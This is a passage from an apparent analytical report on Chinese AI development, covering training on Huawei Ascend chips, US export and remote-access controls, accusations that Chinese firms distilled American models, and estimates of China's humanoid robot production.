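Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE, which has 718 billion parameters, shows that a large model can be trained entirely on Chinese chips. But Huawei also designs those chips, and its engineers know them better than anyone, so other developers may find it harder to do the same.

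GLM-5 is the case people most often misread. Zeng and colleagues write that the model is "full-stack adapted" to seven Chinese chip platforms, including Ascend, from low-level routines to the software that serves users. This describes running the model. SemiAnalysis likewise lists the Chinese chips under hardware support for GLM-5.1. A post on Hugging Face, *GLM-5: China's First Public AI Company Ships a Frontier Model*, restated this more loosely, saying GLM-5 achieves its results "on domestic Chinese hardware", which a reader could easily take to include training.

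*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, is the best detailed account of training on Huawei's Ascend chips. The institute's researchers used the Ascend 910C to further train all the parameters of the finished V4 models on planning and scheduling problems. V4 Pro's average score on such problems rose from 70.2% to 77.3%, and the researchers report that training stayed stable.

Training V4 Pro with publicly available software was slow, using only 11.67% of the chips' theoretical peak speed. Communication took up 52.2% of the chips' working time, mostly to combine partial results and pass data between stages of the model. Traffic to and from the experts, which DeepSeek's overlap method is designed to hide, accounted for just 7.6% of the total because Huawei's system has fast connections.

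Sparse attention, which is meant to reduce calculation, was another problem. It took up about a quarter of the calculation time, more than the main matrix multiplications. The chips had to fetch data for scattered tokens from many different places, and their arithmetic units sat mostly idle in the meantime. The savings from a method like this can vary greatly between kinds of chip.

After rewriting much of the software, the researchers reached a respectable 34.22% of peak speed, so a job that had taken 100 days would take 34. V3's published figures imply that DeepSeek's H800s averaged about a third of their 16-bit peak, although V3 mostly used 8-bit arithmetic, for which the peak is twice as high. The engineering needed to reach that speed on Huawei's Ascend chips, and the extra electricity they use for the same computing, are therefore bigger drawbacks than the final percentage.

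Reliability is harder to judge. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Ascend chips, run into persistent technical problems even with Huawei's engineers on site, and gone back to Nvidia for training. The Shenzhen results are more encouraging, but the researchers started from a model that was already trained. Pre-training V4 Pro meant processing 33 trillion tokens, and even rare faults add up over a run that long.

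AI itself may make the switch easier. The Shenzhen team built an AI agent to write faster routines for Ascend chips. Moonshot AI says an early version of K3 did most of the team's work on such routines late in the model's development. The company also tested K3 on optimizing code for an Nvidia chip and for a chip from another, unnamed maker. Nvidia's advantage rests partly on years of software written for its chips, and it will shrink if models can cheaply rewrite that software for other chips.

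### Whether scarcity caused the efficiency

Some direct evidence supports the popular explanation that export controls forced Chinese developers to become efficient. Nvidia met the 2022 rules by giving the H800 slower connections between chips than the H100, so DeepSeek had an obvious reason to overlap data transfers with computation. Zeng and colleagues also observe that DeepSeek chose V3's number of attention heads to suit the H800, and that this number was wrong for other hardware.

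Many of these ideas are older than the chip shortage or come from companies that don't have one, which weakens the explanation. Google researchers had published work on both mixture of experts and sharing keys and values between attention heads before the controls of October 2022. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models use a mixture of experts and 4-bit weights. Nvidia, which has plenty of chips, mixes linear and full attention in Nemotron-3, one of two models that *KVBuffer* (2026) uses to represent this design. Companies with plenty of chips still gain a lot by halving the cost of each answer.

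The pace of improvement doesn't suggest that scarce compute gave Chinese developers a special advantage either. Moonshot AI estimates that K3's design, training methods and data together made it about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as K2, which came out a year earlier. The estimate for the field as a whole is about 2.8 times a year. Moonshot seems to have kept up with the field, which is impressive for a company with so little compute.

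A proper test would compare the efficiency of the best models from each country, but the leading American companies don't publish the necessary details.

Methods also move between the two countries in both directions. V4 uses a technique from OpenAI that lets an attention head give little weight to all earlier tokens. Zeng and colleagues credit Anthropic with introducing the practice of having a model reason between tool uses, and Nvidia research inspired their search for the best layers to simplify. The American researcher Keller Jordan and colleagues developed Muon, the optimizer used to train K2, K3, V4 and GLM-5, and Moonshot adapted it for very large models. In the other direction, Moonshot contributed code for K3's linear attention to vLLM, a program for running models that began at the University of California, Berkeley.

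Open publication probably helps Chinese developers most by letting them learn from one another. Moonshot uses DeepSeek's compressed cache, Zhipu uses DeepSeek's sparse attention, and DeepSeek uses Moonshot's refinements to the Muon optimizer. China's chips are divided among many companies, but no company has to make every discovery with its own share.

Published techniques can explain why Chinese models are good for their cost. But American developers can copy these techniques too, so they can explain a smaller lag only if the Americans ignore them or adopt them slowly.

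DeepSeek doesn't describe the shortage of chips as a benefit. In December 2025, *DeepSeek-V3.2* said that the gap between open and closed models seemed to be widening, and listed too little compute for post-training as one of three reasons. The shortage probably influenced which problems Chinese engineers worked on first, but they would very likely have built better models with more chips.

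## How much came from imported or rented chips and from copying US models

Chinese developers have fewer high-end chips than their American rivals, but they have always had some. They have bought and rented American-designed chips, and smugglers have brought more into China. American companies also accuse them of training their models on the outputs of American models. If these chips and outputs are the main reason China's lag is short, the US government could lengthen it by cutting off access to them, which it began trying to do in autumn 2026.

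### Six ways to get high-end chips

| Route | Best estimate of its size | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chips bought before the controls of October 2022 | No reliable total | Reports of stockpiles, without counts |
| Weaker versions made for China | No reliable total; 2,048 of them trained DeepSeek-V3 | Strong for V3, from DeepSeek's own report |
| Licensed sales | No reliable total | The rules allow some, but sales figures are missing |
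| Smuggling | Tens of thousands of chips by 2025, perhaps far more since | Outside estimates and criminal charges |
| Rented data centres abroad | Unknown, but probably large | Press reports, unnamed insiders and trade patterns |
| Huawei processors with parts made by TSMC | Computing power of about 1 million H100s | One specialist's estimate |

The largest route for which there is an estimate ran through Taiwan. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures chips for Nvidia and many others, made about three million dies (the pieces of silicon that carry a chip's circuits) for Huawei, which had ordered them through another Chinese company to get around US rules. The RAND researcher Lennart Heim estimates in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* that these dies give China about as much computing power as a million H100s. ChinaTalk put China's total at the equivalent of 2.5 to 2.8 million H100s,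 so this one failure of enforcement could account for more than a third of it.

That share assumes that Huawei turned all the dies into working processors, which also need high-bandwidth memory. China can't yet make this memory at scale, but Heim says Chinese firms stockpiled enough for several years after news of coming restrictions leaked in July 2024, five months before the restrictions took effect. Huawei's processors are also harder to train models on than Nvidia's, so a million H100-equivalents of them are less useful to a developer than a million H100s.

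Weaker American chips mattered more to DeepSeek, which trained V3 on H800s. Nvidia later made the H20, a chip better suited to running models than to training them, and in summer 2025 regained permission to sell it to China, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s Z.ai and America’s Self-Defeating AI Strategy*. Chips bought before October 2022 probably matter much less now, because they are at least four years old.

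Heim wrote in 2025 that even the highest smuggling estimates were typically in the tens of thousands of chips. A single case may now exceed that. Federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, according to *2028* (2026), Anthropic's essay on competition with China. If each chip and its share of the server cost $40,000, the shipments contained more than 60,000 chips. These are only charges, but prosecutors have to support them with evidence, and most smuggling estimates don't have that kind of support.

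### Renting chips in other countries

Rental is the hardest route to measure and may be the most important for training. A Chinese company that can't import a chip can pay a data centre in Malaysia to train its model and send back the weights. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, from January 2025, that ByteDance was a top customer of the American cloud companies Oracle and Google. He also said Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Only part of that capacity serves Chinese customers, and not all of it holds AI chips.

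According to Anthropic, the Financial Times found that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026) that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers, who train on a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese chips.

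National totals may miss chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's estimate that China has about 10% of the world's compute is based on where the chips ended up, so a chip rented in Malaysia would presumably not count as Chinese. The totals could therefore overstate the compute gap for companies such as Alibaba and Moonshot.

Until recently most companies thought that renting chips was legal. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, had advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the customer. In October 2023 BIS banned exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" based in China, but did not say whether the ban covered rental. BIS now maintains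 that the ban did cover it. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks this argument as a retroactive ban.

### The rules in late 2026

BIS normally refuses licences for direct sales of advanced chips to China, a policy known as a presumption of denial. *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a guide by the law firm Katten, describes one limited exception, under which BIS considers sales of lower-performance chips case by case.

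On 19 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the controls to rental. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide a large amount of computing to a company based in China or another restricted country. The rule also covers foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies and, as Katten explains, outside firms that train models for them. Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, unless the recipient is an American company.

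BIS defines a large amount as more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". One chip's performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives 16,000 units, so the limit is:

12,000,000 / 16,000 = 750 H100s

That is low enough to rule out training a leading model. At the speed DeepSeek reported for V3, 750 such chips would need about five months to repeat V3's training and about 15 months to pre-train V4 Pro, which took roughly three times as much computation. The limit applies to a single site or a group of linked sites. A Chinese company could apparently still rent a few hundred chips in each of several unconnected data centres and use them for experiments and serving customers, but not for one large training run.

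BIS will consider each licence application on its merits, so the rule is not an outright ban. VOA reports that data centres that already served Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. There is also some legal doubt about the rule. WilmerHale points out that BIS had earlier pressed Congress to pass a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. The House passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate had not passed it by May.

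### Reports of delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

A week after the rule took effect, Reuters reported that Z.ai had fallen behind schedule. The company had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, in November, but one unnamed insider said the rule could delay the launch until the first quarter of 2027 or later (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, Reuters, carried by The Business Times).

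The rule can't have caused the original delay, because it was only days old when the model was due and existing customers could keep renting. The same insider blamed the delay partly on better American safeguards against distillation. GLM-5.5 is also about four times the size of GLM-5.3, and ordinary engineering problems could easily delay a jump that large.

Moonshot is more exposed. It rents the computers it trains on and prefers overseas suppliers, according to a person who knows its operations. That person said that if Moonshot loses all overseas access, it expects the time between major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more, because data centres in China could not make up the shortfall. Its next main model, Kimi K4, might then arrive around the middle of 2027. Moonshot has also looked for computers to rent in Europe, but the new rule applies there too.

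These accounts come from a few anonymous people, and Chinese companies have some reason to exaggerate the damage if they hope for licences or state support. The accounts are still fairly believable because they match what Chinese developers have said openly about their shortage of compute.

### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers often do this with their own models to make a small, cheap model that behaves like a large one. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model against the competitor's terms.

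The student's developer collects requests, which might be mathematics problems or bugs to fix in a program, and the teacher's responses. These might include final answers, explanations, and the steps the teacher took while using software tools. Records of the teacher's reasoning are especially valuable because they show how it reached an answer. American companies now try to keep most of this reasoning hidden.

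The student then practises predicting the teacher's response one token at a time. Training adjusts its weights to reduce this quantity:

loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

Here n is the number of tokens in the response, p₁ is the probability the student gave to the first token the teacher wrote, p₂ is the probability it gave to the second, and so on. With natural logarithms, a token the student gave a 90% probability adds 0.1 to the sum, while one it gave 1% adds 4.6. Most of the learning therefore happens where the student would have written something different from the teacher.

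A developer that owns both models can also train the student on the probabilities the teacher assigned to every other possible token. An outsider usually sees only the text, so its student learns less from each response. The outsider never gets the teacher's weights, code or training data, as Punto Informatico's *Anthropic vs Alibaba* points out about Claude.

Copying responses works well for skills that show up in the text, such as laying out a proof or choosing the next step in a repair job. It works much less well for broad knowledge, which a model acquires in pre-training from trillions of tokens. A company that collected 150 million exchanges averaging 2,000 tokens each would have 300 billion tokens, a huge amount for post-training but less than 1% of what DeepSeek used to pre-train V4 Pro. A model trained only by imitation is also unlikely to overtake the model it copies, although it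 can improve further through training on tasks with rewards.

Chinese developers can also use American models without training on their answers. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude to build its internal training systems and to research new model designs (Infobae, *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto*, 2026). This is ordinary use of an AI assistant, though Anthropic bars Alibaba from its service. It could speed up Chinese research even without distillation.

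### The accusations and the denials

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI made similar accusations around the same time. In April the White House also alleged "industrial-scale" campaigns, which it said let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

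Anthropic's numbers then rose steeply. In June it told American lawmakers that people linked to Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, a claim Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* describes. By September its count for Alibaba was 151 million. The two periods overlap, so the figures should not be added together. Infobae gives the September figures company by company:

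| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 3.4 million | June and July | 56,000 |

Not all of these exchanges were necessarily training data. Anthropic says DeepSeek and Moonshot passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and that Moonshot presented the replies to them as Kimi's. Anthropic says Moonshot also kept at least some of these exchanges to train on, according to NDTV Profit's *China Probes AI Startups DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Claude Data Routing, Breaches*.

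OpenAI has given less detail. According to VOA, the company says it stopped an attempt to extract hidden reasoning from its models and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot.

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The agencies called this practice, known as distillation, "the core" of the companies' strategy, CyberScoop reports. In November the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee went further, concluding that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" depends on capabilities extracted from American models.

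The committees drew on the agencies' advisory and consulted American AI developers, so their finding is not fully independent. More importantly, the number of exchanges doesn't show how much they improved a model. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) observes that the disclosures don't measure distillation's role in China's AI industry. Measuring it would require training the same model with and without the copied answers and comparing the results, which only the Chinese developers could do with their own models.

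Moonshot denies that distillation produced Kimi K3's performance, and told China's National Business Daily in July that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. According to TechRadar, the Chinese Embassy in Washington has rejected the wider accusations and said that Beijing "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property. Yet China has reportedly opened investigations into DeepSeek and Moonshot over the claim that they sent users' private requests to Claude. If those reports are right, Chinese authorities take at least that part of Anthropic's account seriously, though they seem concerned about the leak of Chinese data rather than the copying.

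Moonshot's denial and Anthropic's accusation could both be largely true. The design changes in K3 are real, and outsiders can see them in the published weights. But a better design mostly helps in pre-training, so Moonshot could also have used copied answers to improve the model in post-training.

### Nathan Lambert's case against the copying explanation

Lambert, the AI researcher who writes Interconnects, argues in *GLM-5.3* that distillation, or training on another model's answers, is not the major factor. GLM-5.3's gains came from post-training, mainly reinforcement learning with more tasks and more compute. This training needs "environments", simulated workplaces in which a model attempts a task and a program checks the result. Collecting another model's answers doesn't give a developer these environments or the systems for running thousands of them at once.

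Lambert thinks speed of release matters more. Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months, and Z.ai can use those months to improve its model. Chinese companies can also buy training environments, sometimes from the same American data companies that supply the leading American laboratories. The House committees also found that American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese models. Such purchases could make Chinese and American models good at the same things without any copying.

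Anthropic's figures partly support Lambert. If copying were the main factor, the companies that copied most should have the best models. Zhipu had by far the fewest exchanges of the four, yet in August its GLM-5.3 shared first place among Chinese models on the Artificial Analysis index. Alibaba had more than 40 times as many exchanges, and none of its models ranked as high. But Anthropic can count only what it detects, and Zhipu may have collected better material or used other American models. And by November, Alibaba had the best Chinese model for front-end coding.

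Unlike Lambert, the people who spoke to Reuters said that safeguards against distillation had slowed both Z.ai and Moonshot. One said Moonshot had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models because Anthropic's and OpenAI's had become harder to use. Moonshot probably would not have gone to this trouble if distillation were of little value. Copied solutions could also help a model start to succeed at tasks it would otherwise always fail, and reinforcement learning could then improve it much more.

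Lambert is probably right that copying is not the main factor, but its effect could still be substantial. Epoch AI roughly guesses that distillation cuts the compute a developer needs severalfold, which would shorten the lag by several months.

### What would separate the explanations

The restrictions create a natural experiment because they cut off different kinds of help at different times and affect some companies more than others. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that measures against distillation should soon slow updates to existing models, while limits on renting chips should mainly affect the big pre-training runs behind new flagship models.

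| If this matters most | What should happen to the lag | Where it should show |
|---|---|---|
| Copied answers | It grows from autumn 2026 | Updates to existing models, at companies that relied most on copying |
| Rented chips | It grows during 2027 | New flagships, at Moonshot and Alibaba more than at Zhipu and DeepSeek |
| Chinese developers' own work | It stays about the same | Little difference between companies |

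Autumn 2026 partly fits the first row. The American lead grew, and GLM-5.5 was late. But stronger American releases also widened the gap, and would have done so even if Chinese developers had kept improving at their old pace. Chinese developers did continue to improve, at least in front-end coding. The leading Chinese model in that area came from Alibaba, which Anthropic accuses of the most copying. However, Alibaba could have trained it on answers collected before the safeguards improved.

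The autumn provides almost no evidence about the effect of rental, because existing rental arrangements could continue until February. Even a large cut in compute might be hard to detect at first. If a developer lost half its compute and effective compute kept growing seven- to elevenfold a year, it would eventually fall about three and a half to four months further behind. Kimi K3's measured lag was already uncertain by several months, so a single new model could not reveal a change of that size.

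A better test would ignore American releases and follow Chinese progress alone. The best Chinese score on Epoch's index rose by about one point a month between DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and K3 in July 2026. If that pace continued, the score would reach about 163 in January 2027 and 169 in July. Scores well below these would suggest that the restrictions were working, especially if Moonshot fell further below its own trend than Zhipu did. This test avoids the largest source of confusion, but it isn't perfect, because Chinese developers can also learn more by copying stronger American models.

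### Whether stricter controls could secure a long lead

In May 2026 Anthropic forecast that the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it acted against chip smuggling, overseas chip rental and the distillation of US models. Anthropic argues that an advantage in compute grows over time, because more chips allow more experiments, which yield better methods, and the resulting models help build their successors.

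Anthropic, the main source of the figures on distillation, has a commercial interest in this. It sells closed models that compete with cheap Chinese ones, and it would gain customers if the Chinese models came out later or were worse. But DeepSeek and Alibaba's Justin Lin have also described the shortage of compute as a serious handicap, so the claim that controls hold China back doesn't depend on Anthropic's word.

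The lower end of the forecast is plausible. Anthropic cites a study in which tighter controls leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China. At the growth rates used earlier for compute and training methods, that gap amounts to a lag of 12 to 15 months, and a lag of 24 months would require a gap of roughly 50 to 125 times. Faster progress alone would not lengthen the lead, because it would also shorten the time a follower needs to reach any given level. A 24-month lead would require American developers to speed up while Chinese developers did not, for example because the best models for AI research stayed inside American companies.

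Critics reply that export controls give China a reason to make its own chips. An opinion article in Hindustan Times argued in August 2025 that Huawei was quickly filling the gap left by Nvidia and that Washington was "surrendering control to Beijing". Its main example was Zhipu's GLM-4.5, which ran on only eight Nvidia H20 chips, but running a finished model on a few American-designed chips doesn't show that China can do without them.

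The general argument is stronger than that example. A Chinese company that can buy Nvidia's chips has little reason to put up with Huawei's software, and every company that switches to Huawei gives it money and experience. Moonshot now plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training, which it might not have considered if renting had stayed easy.

Anthropic answers that Beijing was spending heavily on its chip industry years before the controls, and that the results remain small. It cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. That percentage could fall even if Huawei's output grew quickly, as long as Nvidia's grew faster. Huawei's chips are also less powerful, and Heim estimates that it might take 300,000 of its 910Cs to match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s.

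Much of the disagreement comes from treating two kinds of control as one. Limits on selling and renting chips increase demand for Huawei's chips, while limits on chip-making machines reduce how many Huawei can supply. If the limits on machines are effective, the extra demand mostly leads to longer waits and higher prices. The critics' prediction becomes much more likely if China learns to make the machines or keeps getting them from abroad.

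The record since 2022 can't show what strict controls would do, because the controls so far have had gaps. China still got computing power they were meant to deny it, through the TSMC dies, the H800 and rented data centres. Chan expects stricter rules to widen the gap in the near term but make China's industry less vulnerable later, so supporters of the controls could be right at first and critics right later. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance.

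## Who makes and buys humanoid robots

Chinese companies make most of the world's humanoid robots despite limits on chips. These robots have a roughly human shape, usually with two arms and either legs or a wheeled base. Market researchers agree that China leads in production, but their totals differ widely, partly because the industry has no settled definition of a humanoid. China's first national standards for these robots do not take effect until April 2027, according to 24 Chasa's *Акциите на китайския производител на роботи Unitree поскъпнаха с над 16%*.

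### Where the figure of 90% comes from

A common claim is that China made about 90% of the humanoids produced in 2025. MERICS's *Embodied AI* gives China's output as 12,800 robots and cites two news reports. One of them, from The Robot Report, takes its numbers from the research firm Omdia, which estimated that companies shipped about 13,000 humanoids worldwide. If so, 12,800 robots would be about 98% of the total rather than 90%.

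The most likely explanation is a correction to one company's figure. Omdia first credited the Hangzhou company Unitree with 4,200 robots (TechNode, 2026), but *宇树科技73天过会 人形机器人第一股将至* (张, 2026), which draws on the company's prospectus, reports that Unitree shipped more than 5,500. Using Unitree's own number raises the world total to about 14,300, and 12,800 is 90% of that. Omdia seems to have revised its estimate too, since Fortune (2026) later cited an Omdia figure of more than 5,000 for Unitree.

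Omdia's definition of a humanoid is broad. AgiBot, the largest maker in its count, sells full-size, half-size and wheeled models, according to the Shanghai government's *AgiBot gains lead in world humanoid robot uptrend* (2026). Unitree leaves wheeled versions out of its list of humanoids, according to saranormous's (2026) translation of its March filing. The term "full-size" is also unclear. The research firm IDC counted 1,300 full-size robots among AgiBot's 5,200, according to CGTN's *IDC report* (2026). Yet the Shenzhen company UBTech says it was the only company to deliver more than 1,000 full-size robots that year, according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size*.

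Counterpoint Research, CCID Media (part of a Chinese industry research centre) and HRAA, a Chinese industry alliance, have also published totals for 2025. Counterpoint's total appears in Robotics and Automation News (2026), CCID's in Hangzhou government's *Unitree IPO a boost to robotics sector* (2026), and HRAA's in CNMRA. The Chinese shares come from the same reports, except for IDC's, which is in its *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026), and CCID's, which is in Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*.

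| Who counted | What they counted | Total for 2025 | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omdia | Shipments worldwide | About 13,000 | – |
| Counterpoint | Installations worldwide | About 16,000 | Over 80% installed in China |
| IDC | Shipments worldwide | About 18,000 | 95% made by Chinese companies |
| CCID Media | Shipments by Chinese makers | 14,400 | About 80% of the world total |
| HRAA | Shipments by Chinese makers | About 20,000 | – |

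Counterpoint's 80% is the share of robots that went to China, so it doesn't conflict with a higher share made there. The other two shares conflict with each other. If 14,400 robots were 80% of the world total, that total was 18,000. IDC has the same total but attributes 95% of it to Chinese companies. Fortune reports that the bank Barclays puts China's share at around 85%. "Between 80% and 95%" is therefore a safer description than 90%. American makers had a tiny share on any count, and Omdia found that Figure AI and Tesla each shipped a few hundred robots or fewer.

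### Shipments in 2026

Companies shipped more humanoids in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000, almost four times as many as a year earlier. IDC counted about 25,000, according to Webtekno's *İnsansı Robot Sevkiyatında %432'lik Rekor Artış (Yakında İşletmelerde Görmeye Başlayacağız)*. Smart Analytics Global, a Californian firm, counted 19,100, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026).

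| Maker | Counterpoint | IDC | Smart Analytics Global |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot (China) | 9,700 | 8,600 | 8,400 |
| Unitree (China) | Over 7,000 | 5,000 | 5,900 |
| Galbot (China) | Over 1,100 | 400 | – |
| UBTech (China) | About 1,000 | 900 | – |
| Booster Robotics (China) | – | 1,000 | – |
| Leju (China) | 650 | 460 | – |
| Figure AI (United States) | – | Dozens | – |
| All makers | Over 22,000 | 25,000 | 19,100 |
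| Made by Chinese companies | – | Over 95% | Over 97% |

IDC gives the highest total, although Counterpoint gives higher figures for most of the large companies. The ten makers on Webtekno's list account for only about 17,300 of IDC's 25,000 robots. Figure AI ranks tenth with a few dozen, so the companies below it could hardly have shipped the other 7,700. Either the list leaves out some larger makers or the total is too high.

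Chinese industry bodies give much larger numbers. HRAA claims more than 30,000 robots for Chinese makers alone, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026), and another association claims more than 40,000, according to World Journal's *全球人形機器人 中包辦97%產量* (2026). These counts may include small makers and simple robots that the research firms leave out.

Chinese companies made more than 95% of the humanoid robots shipped globally in the first half of the year, and Chinese customers bought 78% of them, according to Webtekno's account of IDC data. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) appears to disagree because it uses the buyers' share but says China "shipped" the robots.

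Counterpoint counted another 16,000 robots shipped in the third quarter, for a total of more than 38,000 in nine months, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026). AgiBot had 28.8% of the quarter's shipments and Unitree 26.1%. UBTech rose to 19.8%, or about 3,200 robots, roughly three times what it shipped in the first half. New lifelike models for jobs such as greeting visitors contributed to the increase.

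These figures exclude industrial robots, most of which are mechanical arms fixed in one place for tasks such as assembly or sorting. The International Federation of Robotics tracks them using an established definition, so its figures are more reliable. Over five years, factories in China installed more industrial robots than factories in all other countries combined, MERICS reports from the federation's data, and in 2024 Chinese companies supplied 57% of their home market. China made 794,781 industrial robots in the first nine months of 2026, according to 24 Chasa. That is about 21 times Counterpoint's figure for humanoids worldwide, so any lead in humanoids is in a very small industry.

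### Why China can build them cheaply

Humanoid robots share many parts with electric cars, and China already makes those parts in huge numbers. The table combines MERICS's account with those in the Carnegie Endowment study *Embodied AI* (Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer, 2025) and *China Could Dominate the Physical AI Future* (Schmidt and Xu, 2026).

| Part | What it does | China's strength | What it still needs from abroad |
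|---|---|---|---|
| Motors | Move the joints | Many suppliers, and the rare earths for strong magnets | Advanced servo motors, which control position precisely |
| Gears and screws | Turn a motor's fast spin into slow, strong movement | Leaderdrive is among the largest makers of harmonic reducers, a compact kind of gear | Special ball screws, 90% of them from one German and two Japanese companies |
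| Sensors | Measure distance, touch and force | About 70% of the market for lidar, which measures distance with lasers | Six-axis force sensors |
| Batteries | Supply power | Shared production with electric cars | – |
| Onboard computer | Runs the AI model | Some local chip developers | Nvidia's Jetson modules |

China is strong in robot parts but doesn't lead in all of them. A Chinese ranking that MERICS cites gives Japan an A for motors, gears, screws and sensors, China and Europe a B, and the United States a C. The United States gets an A for computing and data processing. China's main advantage over Japan is probably that it has many suppliers and robot makers close together, which makes changing a design quicker and cheaper.

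Reliance on Nvidia is the weakest point in the Chinese supply chain. Unitree, AgiBot, UBTech, Galbot and EngineAI were among the first companies to receive its Jetson Thor module, and several of them also train robots in Nvidia's simulation software. US export controls have focused on data-centre chips rather than chips like these, but MERICS thinks that could change as robot chips become more powerful. A ban would hurt Chinese robot makers, and their access to cheap motors wouldn't make up for it, but Nvidia would also lose many of its robotics customers.

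MERICS lists Unitree's G1 at about €11,650, Tesla's Optimus at roughly €25,800 and Boston Dynamics' Atlas at €120,000 or more. It calls them comparable, but Unitree classes the G1 as medium-sized, below its full-size H1, according to *宇树科技 IPO路演 募资近半投向“大脑”研发* (郑, 2026). Chinese humanoids for industrial work average 300,000 to 500,000 yuan, or about €36,000 to €62,500. That is far less than Atlas but more than Optimus, so China's price advantage is clearest in small robots. The cheapest, Noetix's Bumi, costs $1,400 but is meant for families and education.

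The same caution applies to falling prices. Unitree's average humanoid price fell from 593,400 yuan in 2023 to 167,600 yuan in 2025, according to eWeek's *Humanoid Robots Go Public*, but much of the fall came from selling the smaller G1 instead of the H1. Unitree also earned less on each sale. Its gross margin on humanoids, the share of revenue left after production costs, fell from 88% to 63%. Even so, that margin leaves a lot of room:

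production cost = 167,600 × (1 − 0.63) ≈ 62,000 yuan, or about $9,000

Unitree could halve its average price and still cover the cost of making each robot, but not the cost of its research. The manufacturing cost is low partly because Unitree makes core parts itself.

Guotai Securities calculated that a humanoid becomes worth buying for factory work at about 160,000 yuan, two years' pay for a worker earning 80,000 yuan a year. This assumes the robot replaces a whole worker. UBTech's founder has said that humanoids are only half as efficient as people, which would lower the break-even price to 80,000 yuan unless the robot worked twice the hours.

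### State plans, local funds and robot schools

In March 2025, the Chinese government's annual work report mentioned embodied AI (AI that acts in the physical world through a machine) for the first time. Embodied AI is also a priority in the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030. Provinces and cities carry out much of this national policy. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer describe a rough division of labour in which Beijing concentrates on chips, Shanghai on components, and Guangdong and Zhejiang on complete robots.

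The local funds that support robot makers are hard to compare. Beijing's 100-billion-yuan fund ($14.3 billion) covers AI as well as robotics and runs for 15 years, while Shanghai's is specifically for embodied AI and began with 560 million yuan ($77 million). Some local governments also support buyers by paying up to 30% of the cost of automation projects or subsidising purchases of humanoids.

Public money also pays for training centres, because robots lack the kind of data that made language models possible. The internet holds an enormous amount of text but few records of what a hand feels when it picks up a cup. In several Chinese cities, robots practise in mock shops, homes and care facilities while the centres record what they see and do. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a study from Georgetown's CSET, reports that a Shanghai centre aimed to collect 10 million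 data entries by the end of 2025. A Beijing centre assembled RoboMIND, a dataset in a standard format that developers can use with different robots.

Sharing matters because each company's robots have different joints and sensors, so data from one may be of little use to another. A common format could save dozens of companies from collecting the same data separately. But the centres don't remove all the waste, and Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer warn that provinces may fund the same things, as they did with electric cars. That industry ended up with severe overcapacity but also world-leading companies, so duplication alone doesn't show that the policy will fail.

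### The argument that robots lead to general intelligence

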